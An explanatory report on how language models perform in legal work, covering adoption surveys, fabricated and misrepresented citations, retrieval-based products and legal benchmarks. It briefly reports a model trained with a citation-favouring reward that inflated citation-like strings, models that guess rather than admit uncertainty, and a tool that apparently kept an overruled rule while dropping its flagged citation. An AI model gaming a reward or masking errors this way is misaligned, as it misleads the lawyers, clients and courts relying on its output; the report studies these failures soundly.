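# How well AI performs in legal practice, and what lawyers risk by filing its output unchecked

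## How lawyers use language models and what kinds of error result

A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Lawyers use these systems to look up the law, draft letters, contracts and court filings, and summarise large sets of documents. The output is often correct, but its errors usually read as fluently as the rest, so a busy lawyer may pass them on without noticing. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court in 2023 penalised lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. Courts on several continents have since dealt with similar filings.

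### Who uses them, and for what

Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 surveys range from 46% to 83%, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) found that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. The 83% figure comes from *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), which drew its 760 responses from law firms and corporate legal departments, where an employer can buy the tools and encourage people to use them.

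The third survey, by the software company 8am, shows that adoption rates depend on whether the question is about individuals or firms. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 69% of the survey's more than 1,300 respondents used general-purpose AI tools for work, but only 46% of firms had adopted such tools. Some respondents therefore probably use tools that their firms neither chose nor vetted. Not all respondents were lawyers (24% were paralegals), 83% came from firms of five lawyers or fewer, and they answered in September and October 2025, so the figures are more than a year old. People interested in AI are also more likely to fill in a survey about it, which may inflate the numbers in all three surveys.

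Much of this work never reaches a court. Among 8am's respondents who used general-purpose tools, 58% used them to draft correspondence, 58% to do general research and 47% to summarise documents. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 attorneys, lists contract review among the fast-growing uses. If a model misreads a contract clause or a letter of advice misstates the law, no judge or opposing lawyer is there to catch the mistake, and it may not be discovered until a dispute years later, if at all.

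### Authorities and citations

Some errors in court work are unusually easy to expose because lawyers have to cite sources for the law they rely on. A lawyer who argues that a contract is void, for example, must support the argument with an authority, meaning a case, statute or rule. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, earlier court decisions are themselves a source of law, and courts follow them under a principle called *stare decisis*.

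Courts do not have to follow every earlier decision. Painter and Mayer (2017), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a handout for Georgetown law students, distinguish binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow or ignore. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit binds the federal trial courts in its region but not California's state courts, though California is in that region. On questions of California law, the California Supreme Court binds the federal courts. A real, relevant and well-reasoned case can therefore carry little weight if the wrong court decided it.

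Lawyers point to a case with a compressed reference. Salisbury University's *Legal Research* guide takes this one apart:

*Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994)

The names are those of the parties. The number 60 is the volume, "F.3d" is the reporter, or series of volumes, that contains the decision (here the third series of the Federal Reporter), and 913 is the page on which the case begins. The second page number, 915, is the pinpoint, or pincite, which gives the exact page that supports the lawyer's statement. The brackets contain the court (the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit) and the year.

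A citation tells readers where to find a case. Martin (2013) explains in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* that a citation without a note also represents that a clear holding by a majority of the court supports the writer's proposition, and that nothing later in the case has affected its authority. The writer is supposed to add a note if the passage comes from a dissent or a higher court has since reversed the decision, so readers take the absence of a note to mean that neither is true.

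A false citation is hard to spot by eye because the format is rigid and public, so any imitation looks professional, and experienced readers learn to skim past citations to follow the argument. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a small example, in which researchers trained a legal model with a reward that favoured producing citations. The number of citation-like strings per answer rose about tenfold. In one audit, all 12 case names that the software extracted passed an automatic check of their form. One of them, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Some of the others were shortened versions of longer names and may have referred to real cases, but only a search of a case database could confirm which.

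### How a model produces a false citation

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text until it assigns high probability to text of that kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this leads to plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. Unless the birthday appeared often enough in the training text for the model to reproduce it, the model can only generate a plausible date.

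Their proof treats the model as a true-or-false classifier. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The share that this procedure gets wrong is err_iiv ("iiv" for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

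where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements over the number of possible erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For something like birthdays both corrections are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So where true and false are hard to tell apart, errors have to follow. One consequence is easy to state: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

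A case citation seems to combine a form as regular as spelling with a nearly arbitrary link between a particular case and "volume 60, page 913". Models should therefore do well on landmark cases, which thousands of documents cite, and worse on obscure ones. Newer models also cite more obscure cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents. The oldest cited mostly famous cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105.

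Kalai and colleagues blame the second stage of training, and the tests that guide it, for models guessing instead of answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help the score, and developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 real US opinions. Each model was given a description of the legal problem and asked to name the cases the court had relied on, without access to a database. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. An instruction not to guess made some models do this less often but had little effect on others. With that instruction, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's failed answers that named a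 case or citation fell from 100% to 62.7%, but the model got no better at finding the right cases.

The scores understate how well the models did, because a real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court did not cite it. The models are also old, with none newer than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, has more recent results for 33 models answering from memory. All 13 proprietary models cited non-existent statute sections never or almost never, while some weaker models did so in more than a tenth of their citations. Statutes are probably easier to cite correctly than cases, because there are fewer of them and each appears in more documents. Still, not every model routinely invents citations anymore.

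### Retrieval, and the products built on it

The usual engineering remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from retrieved text instead of from memory. The system searches a database and places the best-matching passages in the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, normally with links to them. A citation copied from a retrieved opinion is very likely to be real.

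Legal tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) search for relevant text and give it to a language model, but a case they find may still be the wrong one. The search can miss the case that matters or return one that isn't binding in the dispute, and the model can overstate what a passage supports. Chen and colleagues point out that case law is hard to search because opinions are long, numerous and full of references to each other. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which commercial RAG tools for lawyers produced hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported output, on 17% to 33% of queries.

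Lawyers use language models through roughly three kinds of product. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT answers from its training or from a web search, and ordinarily cannot access the subscription databases that lawyers use. A legal research product uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from documents in such a database. CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, draws on the company's Westlaw collection. A document agent works mainly on the client's own files. Given a stack of contracts, it plans a series of steps, reads the documents and fills in a table of, for example, notice periods. Its output may contain no legal citations, and its typical mistakes concern facts and wording.

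General-purpose models and legal research tools are becoming harder to tell apart. In *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis*, a marketing page for Thomson Reuters, Ju warns that general-purpose models do not connect to Westlaw, but the same page advertises a link that brings CoCounsel into Claude. Knowing that a lawyer "used Claude" is therefore no longer enough to tell whether the answer came from the model's memory or from a legal database.

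LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work*, based on a January 2026 survey of 848 UK legal professionals, reports that lawyers roughly keep chatbots for emails and specialist tools for research, though LexisNexis sells specialist tools. The division is less clear in Texas. Among attorneys there who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw or CoCounsel, and the most common purpose is legal research.

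### Five ways a citation can be wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that courts had complained about into five types. In the table, the examples of a wrong pinpoint and an altered quotation are errors the researchers put into real briefs to build a test. The other three examples come from actual filings.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Search for the case |
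| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as 2019 WL 1396975. That Westlaw number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Look up the number and compare the names |
| Wrong pinpoint page | "830 F.3d at 511" in place of "830 F.3d at 514" | Open the page |
| Altered quotation | A dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" becomes one that "resides within those exclusions" | Search the opinion for the exact words |
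| Misdescribed holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must show. The opinion contains no such rule. | Read the opinion and understand it |

A quick database search exposes the first type, the fabricated citation that makes the news. The last type, a misrepresented authority, is harder to catch because the case is real and the link works. Only someone who reads the opinion with the argument in mind will see the problem. The middle types vary in seriousness. A pinpoint citation that is three pages off wastes a reader's time, and lawyers made that mistake long before AI. Liu and colleagues' checking software found several citation errors in briefs that predate language models. A changed word in a quotation may also be harmless, unless the case depends on that word.

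With current models, citations to real authorities that do not support the claim may well be more common than citations to invented ones, and they are harder to catch. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations that 15 models made to legal provisions. Only 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real one that did not support the claim. A lawyer who checked only that each provision existed would have missed nearly all of these errors. Accuracy varied widely, from 23.1% for the weakest model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. Colombian law rests largely on codes, so the proportions may not carry over to American case law.

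The five types also don't cover the citation of a real case that a higher court has since reversed. Such a citation can have the right name and page, an exact quotation and a fair account of the holding, and so pass every check in the table, but it is false by Martin's account of what a bare citation represents.

### Omission

That reversed case partly resembles another kind of error, in which the text omits something important. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, which a reader can check on the page, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the system never found or a material fact left out of a summary. Nothing in the output shows that something is missing. Williams, who works in the New York court system, cites a judge there who considers "jurisdictional slippage" a major problem in AI-generated filings, meaning that they ignore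 controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Such a filing may still cite only genuine cases.

Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle". This slightly overstates the problem, because a specialist will often notice that the leading case is missing, and a second search with a different tool takes less work than starting again. But both remedies require knowledge or sources that the first draft did not draw on, and a litigant without a lawyer usually has neither. The same difficulty arises in legal work that never reaches a court. If an agent reviews 200 contracts and reports that three of them restrict a sale of the company, the lawyer can check those three in a few minutes, but has to go back to the other 197 to find out whether there was a fourth.

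## How legal benchmarks are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a known standard for a good answer, so researchers can give the same tasks to many models and compare the results. In law, a benchmark also helps reveal omissions, because the people who built it have already done the research and can check a model's memo against a list of what it should include.

### Short questions: LegalBench

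LegalBench, the best-known older benchmark, consists mostly of questions with short answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, count about 91,000 items in it, drawn from 36 collections of legal text. Different items test whether a model can spot that a fact matters to a legal issue, recall a rule, apply one, or interpret a clause. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Models that answered Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, got it wrong.

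Current models do well on this kind of test. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, Claude Fable 5 led on 13 October with 88.6%. But a November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 82.2%, so two years of rapid progress have added only about six points. Some of the remaining errors may be due to ambiguous questions. Rule 5 does deal with notice, for example, and a lawyer might reasonably ask which notice the questioner meant.

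A high LegalBench score is also weak evidence that a model can do legal research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fifth on LegalBench, with 87.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 53rd, with 83.6%. But on the research benchmark described next, Opus 4.8 gets more than twice as many questions right as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Longer answers are harder to score. Hu and colleagues explain that researchers have often measured how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer, for example by looking for shared strings of words. This is a poor way to mark legal advice, because "the client may stop paying" and "the client may not stop paying" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. Newer benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that experts write for each task.

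### One question from start to score

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Vals AI's set of 413 questions on US law. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question took about four attorney-hours, or some 1,650 hours in total.

One of the five published questions concerns a Virginia haulier that chose two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company bought the trailers and leased them to the haulier under a lease that made the payments unconditional. Four months after delivery the trailers broke down, and the manufacturer then went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The issues are whether the haulier can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers. The answer to both is no. Under Virginia law this is a "finance lease", in which a business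 customer that has accepted the goods must keep paying, and the finance company gives no implied warranty that they work.

The attorney who writes a question also writes a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric, and at least one other attorney reviews them. The rubric contains only items that the authors consider necessary for a correct answer, and together these are meant to be sufficient. Rubrics have 9.4 items per question on average, and 12 for the trailers. Each item has a weight of one to three, and at least one item for the central legal conclusion has a weight of three. The authors invent new facts so that models can't have memorised the answer, and they leave out questions on which competent attorneys would disagree. Leaving those questions out makes grading possible, but it excludes strategy, negotiation and much else that clients pay for.

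The question also includes the detail that the finance company gave the haulier a copy of the purchase contract before the haulier signed the lease. This helps to make the deal a finance lease, but a real client might not think to mention it, and a lawyer would have to ask. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, object that every legal benchmark they know of uses facts that a lawyer has already sorted, so the scores are an upper bound on how well AI would do for people who have no lawyer. The objection matters less when a lawyer uses the tool, though even lawyers don't always know at the start which facts they need.

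The model then works on the question as an agent. The software around the model, called a harness, lets it search the web and a database of court opinions, open pages, and search what it has collected. The model has three hours, though 95% of runs finish within about 50 minutes.

A second language model, the model judge, marks each criterion as met or not. A source check also fails the whole answer if any link is invalid. The main score, the all-pass rate, is the share of questions on which the answer meets every criterion and passes the source check. A secondary score, the weighted pass rate, gives partial credit.

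Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the trailer question under all-pass scoring. Claude cited eight authorities, all genuine, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi met all 12 but cited no authority.

This method can still let errors through. The source check confirms that a link works and leads to the authority named, but the scoring would miss a misrepresentation of that authority unless one of the criteria covered it. And because the rubric lists only what an answer must contain, adding a false statement may not lower the score. Models add a lot of material. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words, compared with 536 for the attorneys' reference answers.

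### Whether a model can grade the answers

GPT-5.4 grades every answer in Legal Research Bench. To test it, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade 45 answers to 15 of the questions, which came to 341 criteria, and took the majority's verdict as correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 87.4% of the criteria. Some of this is luck, because two graders who each pass about two-thirds of the criteria will agree on about 56% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

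κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) ≈ 0.715

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The attorneys had 83.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.644, and Vals AI concludes from this comparison that the model is closer to the majority than individual attorneys are.

That conclusion may be wrong. The paper's text describes the 83.4% as agreement between an attorney and the majority, but the note to its table describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys, which is a harder test. If the note is right, all three attorneys must have agreed on about 75% of the criteria and split two to one on the rest. An average attorney would then have agreed with the majority about 92% of the time (75% plus two-thirds of 25%), more often than GPT-5.4 did. The 92% overstates the attorneys' agreement, though,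 because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority.

For the all-pass rate, the verdict on the whole answer matters more. GPT-5.4's verdict on whole answers matched the majority's 86.7% of the time, against a human baseline of 87.9%. The model therefore seems to grade about as well as a lawyer, at least on 45 answers. It is slightly too strict, so even a perfect set of answers would probably score below 100%.

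### Results on Legal Research Bench

Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right but earned 85.4% of the available rubric points. Minor faults don't explain most of the gap. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one criterion of the highest weight, which is reserved for points such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every criterion and failed only because of a bad source.

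Without tools, the models did far worse. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model without tools scored below the weakest model with them. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models did poorly when they had to name cases from memory. But searching more did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% fully right, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 and scored 42.9%.

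Questions that involved several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states, were the hardest. Models got 20.4% of these fully right, compared with 29.9% of the rest. All 13 models showed this gap, and longer rubrics do not explain it. Questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average. The subject mattered even more. Models averaged 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law.

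The live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses only the 208 questions that the company keeps private for testing. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 116 correct answers (55.8%), and three other models each got 115. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the spring models, scores 43.8% on the same questions, 12 points lower than the current leader. The best score is now 80% in health law but still only 45.5% in family law.

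### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Much legal work starts from a folder of documents rather than a question. Harvey, which sells AI systems to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026 to test agents on this kind of work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the three parts of each task: an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to a junior lawyer; a set of files; and a document the agent must produce.

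In one example, a client wants to buy a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find every contract clause that takes effect when the company changes hands, assess the risks and write a memo for the board. The files include eight important contracts and other papers that may not matter. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files, and the rubric breaks these into 57 criteria. One criterion is whether the memo notes that one licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Others concern the total financial exposure, or definitions that differ between contracts.

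Harvey based the tasks on real client matters but built a pipeline to generate documents and scenarios, which partly explains how it made so many. The benchmark launched with about 1,250 tasks and 75,000 criteria. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a separate leaderboard for the public tasks, now lists 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria. Harvey also keeps 120 private tasks for testing.

Scores started very low. In Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), from late May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, fully passed 7.1% of tasks at about $51 each. Runs in which an agent checked and then revised its draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score is 7.1%, though better agents may simply revise more. By 19 November, on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and fully passed 27.1% of the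 private tasks, at about $11 each.

### How 96% of criteria becomes 27% of tasks

Suppose a task has *n* criteria and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all of them is then

P(all pass) = *p*ⁿ

The public tasks have about 60 criteria each (75,000 divided by 1,250). If the private tasks are similar, a model that meets 96.3% of criteria should pass 0.963⁶⁰ of the tasks, or about 10%. It would have to meet 98.9% of the criteria to pass half the tasks, and 99.8% to pass nine in ten. A low all-pass rate is therefore partly a result of long rubrics. On Legal Research Bench, too, the average all-pass rate falls from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on questions with 13 or more.

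But Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks, not 10%. The formula's estimate is too low because failures cluster, for at least two reasons. One is that some tasks are harder than others. If a model met 99% of the criteria on half of the tasks and 93.6% on the other half, its average would still be 96.3%, but it would fully pass 55% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones, or 28% overall. That is close to the actual 27.1%, although many other mixtures would give the same number.

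Criteria within a task also depend on one another. In Harvey's example, each planted issue accounts for four to nine criteria, so an agent that never opens the right contract fails several at once. If the model always passed or failed whole issues, the task would in effect have nine criteria, and the formula would give 0.963⁹, or 71%. The actual 27.1% is what the formula would give for about 35 independent criteria.

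The same arithmetic makes all-pass scores very sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. When Harvey corrected the private tasks this autumn, it removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, perhaps one in 400 of the total. Because a task is passed only if every criterion is met, those 17 could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, impossible to pass.

### The same model with different scores

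Harvey's 120 private tasks appear on two independent leaderboards, and the results differ a good deal. Vals AI runs one, and Artificial Analysis, another company that tests AI models, runs the other, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. Vals AI uses an improved version of Harvey's harness, and two model judges grade the answers. Artificial Analysis uses three different judges and also checks each document for material hallucinations, meaning false statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A task with even one gets no credit.

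| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | All-pass rate, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

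The hallucination check probably explains most of the pattern. The first four models lose about half their score or more, while the OpenAI models, which hallucinate much less on these tasks, keep theirs. GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth on Vals AI's list but second on the other list, behind a version of Astra made for legal work. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but made 1.68 material hallucinations per task. It would rank among the best under a rubric that only lists what a memo must contain.

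The check can only lower a score, but two models in the table scored higher with it, so it can't be the whole explanation. The higher scores may be due to chance, since a difference of two points is fewer than three tasks, or to small details of the harness or the judges. Vals AI found that its judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word files, which show the edits in a marked-up contract, and had to fix this. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) lists other differences between the July version and Harvey's original setup, such as requiring the exact file name where Harvey accepted near matches.

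Small gaps between models mean little on a leaderboard with only 120 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads the next two models on Vals AI's list by two and a half tasks, or about two percentage points (half tasks occur because the score averages two judges). The sampling error on a score of 27% is about four percentage points either way, so the lead is too small for a firm to base its choice among the top few models on it.

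Harvey also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. Harvey says it trains its own model on tasks with the same structure, using rubric scores as the reward. That doesn't make the benchmark wrong, and publishing most of it lets others find mistakes. But the public tasks come with their rubrics, so any developer can train on them. Results on the private tasks are therefore more trustworthy.

### Whether one missed criterion is a failure

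Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass scoring with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks. They argue that the report is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal or come to light after closing. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may seem correct.

This argument is convincing for a contract that the agent never opened, since the partner who reads the memo can't see the gap. It is less convincing for severity ratings and formatting choices, which Harvey's rubrics also cover. A partner who disagrees with a rating can change it in a minute, but an all-pass score treats that mistake the same as an unopened contract.

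The right measure depends on how the lawyer plans to use the draft. The all-pass rate roughly estimates how often the work could go out unread, but a careful firm wouldn't send out a junior lawyer's memo unread either. For a firm that reviews every draft, it matters more how many points are missing and whether the reviewer would notice. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by also publishing the share of tasks on which a model missed no more than one or two criteria. Harvey itself gives partial credit when it trains its model, though training needs some reward for near misses to work.

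Neither Drozdov and colleagues nor Grupen and colleagues report how lawyers score on the same rubrics. The reference answers can't stand in for that score, since the rubrics list what their writers thought a correct answer needed. The formula suggests that lawyers might not do very well. A lawyer with a 97% chance of meeting each of 60 independent criteria would fully pass only 16% of tasks, and one with a 99% chance would pass 55%. If missed criteria clustered in the same tasks, both figures would be higher, perhaps by a lot. But the attorneys who graded answers for Legal Research Bench often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, so a good lawyer's memo could fail simply because it put a point differently.

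An all-pass rate of 27% and a score of 96% of criteria therefore don't show whether models are better or worse than junior lawyers at this work. The closest to a direct comparison is an earlier Vals AI test of legal research, which used different questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that AI systems matched or beat lawyers on accuracy in that test.

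## Tests of commercial legal products and of people using AI

Lawyers mostly buy finished products, and a product's database, search system and built-in instructions can make it better or worse than the AI model inside it. Products are harder to test than models because the seller decides who gets access and keeps changing the product. Testing a tool alone also doesn't measure how well lawyers work with it, since they can correct its mistakes, miss them or add new ones.

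### The 2024 test of legal research products

The figure of 17% to 33% for hallucinations in commercial research tools comes from a Stanford-led test in spring 2024. At the time, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's AI to nearly zero. General chatbots had done far worse in an earlier test reported in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), hallucinating on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) objects that this test ignored simple ways to reduce hallucinations.

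Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, checked the sellers' claims with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from a bar exam course. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty were simple factual questions, such as who wrote a given opinion, and 22 had a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't later pick the ones the products got wrong.

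Three graders scored all the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source for something the source did not support. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations, and accurate if it was correct and properly cited. A fourth person, who had not seen the graders' labels, rescored 48 of the answers and gave the same label 85.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.77).

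| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often declined to answer or gave no citation. Its full answers were wrong nearly half the time. *Beyond the Hype*, Ballard's review of legal AI tests for the Oregon State Bar, reports that GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Magesh and colleagues concluded that the answers the two Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

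A single false statement was enough to fail an answer, so the scoring was strict on long ones. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, 60% more than Lexis+ AI's 219, and were about twice as likely to contain a hallucination. Length may therefore explain a good part of the gap, but a lawyer still has to check the whole answer.

### How retrieval failed

When the product made an error, it had usually found a real document but misread it, misapplied it or confused it with something else. Few of the errors were invented cases.

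The most basic failure was to reverse a holding. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. The tools also confused the court with the parties. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over the online game Second Life, the court described the company's announcement that it would recognise players' rights in what they created. Westlaw's tool reported the company's position as the court's ruling.

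Other answers ignored the ranking of courts. In one, the Nebraska Supreme Court supposedly reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do, and the Nebraska court had not mentioned the case. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a newer case that was still good law but described the old standard. LexisNexis' citation checker showed a positive signal for that case, so a lawyer who relied on the signal would have found nothing wrong.

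Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point, and this safety feature may have made one kind of error harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. They suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then left out any citation with a red flag. If so, the rule stayed in the answer without the citation, which would have been the lawyer's quickest way to discover that the rule was bad.

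### The dispute over access

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main AI research tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the main tool. The company objected in *AI on Trial* that Ask Practical Law AI draws only on a collection of practical guides and was designed to decline most other legal questions. The objection is fair, and the product's narrow scope probably accounts for much of the 62% in the table. But Thomson Reuters is badly placed to make it, having refused access to the more suitable product. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the refusals illustrated how little transparency the market had.

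Thomson Reuters then provided access. The company says it did so in the days before publication, while Magesh and colleagues say it was after the first release. In the rerun, the main Westlaw tool answered twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated twice as often.

Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal testing showed accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it". Different questions could produce a gap that large, but trick questions don't seem to be the reason, since the products were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds lawyers really ask.

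Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. One Thomson Reuters executive had used "hallucination" only for authorities that do not exist, and LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep the LexisNexis promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. Thomson Reuters asked for benchmarks and definitions "established in partnership with those working in the industry", in a statement reproduced in infoDOCKET's *AI on Trial* (2024).

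The Stanford study's percentages are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and the Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4. But no later independent test has replaced the figures for these companies. Of the seven independent evaluations that Ballard reviews, only the Stanford study has results for a Westlaw or LexisNexis research product.

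### Products against lawyers

Vals AI published two reports in 2025 that compared legal products with lawyers working without AI. The first, the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, covered seven tasks. Large law firms supplied more than 500 sample questions, with ideal answers and lists of what a correct answer should contain. A model judge checked each answer against the list, and the score was usually the share of items present. Vals AI hired "average" independent lawyers through a legal staffing company. The lawyers had two weeks and believed they were working for an ordinary client.

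| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting clauses and facts | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Marking up a contract | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
| Searching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

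AI has a clear lead only in the first three rows. Its four-point lead on extraction is about the size of the margin of error, and two of the four products scored below the lawyers on that task. Comparing the best of several products with a single group of lawyers also favours the products. One extraction question required finding every passage in a contract that disclaimed a warranty. There were three, and no product found them all.

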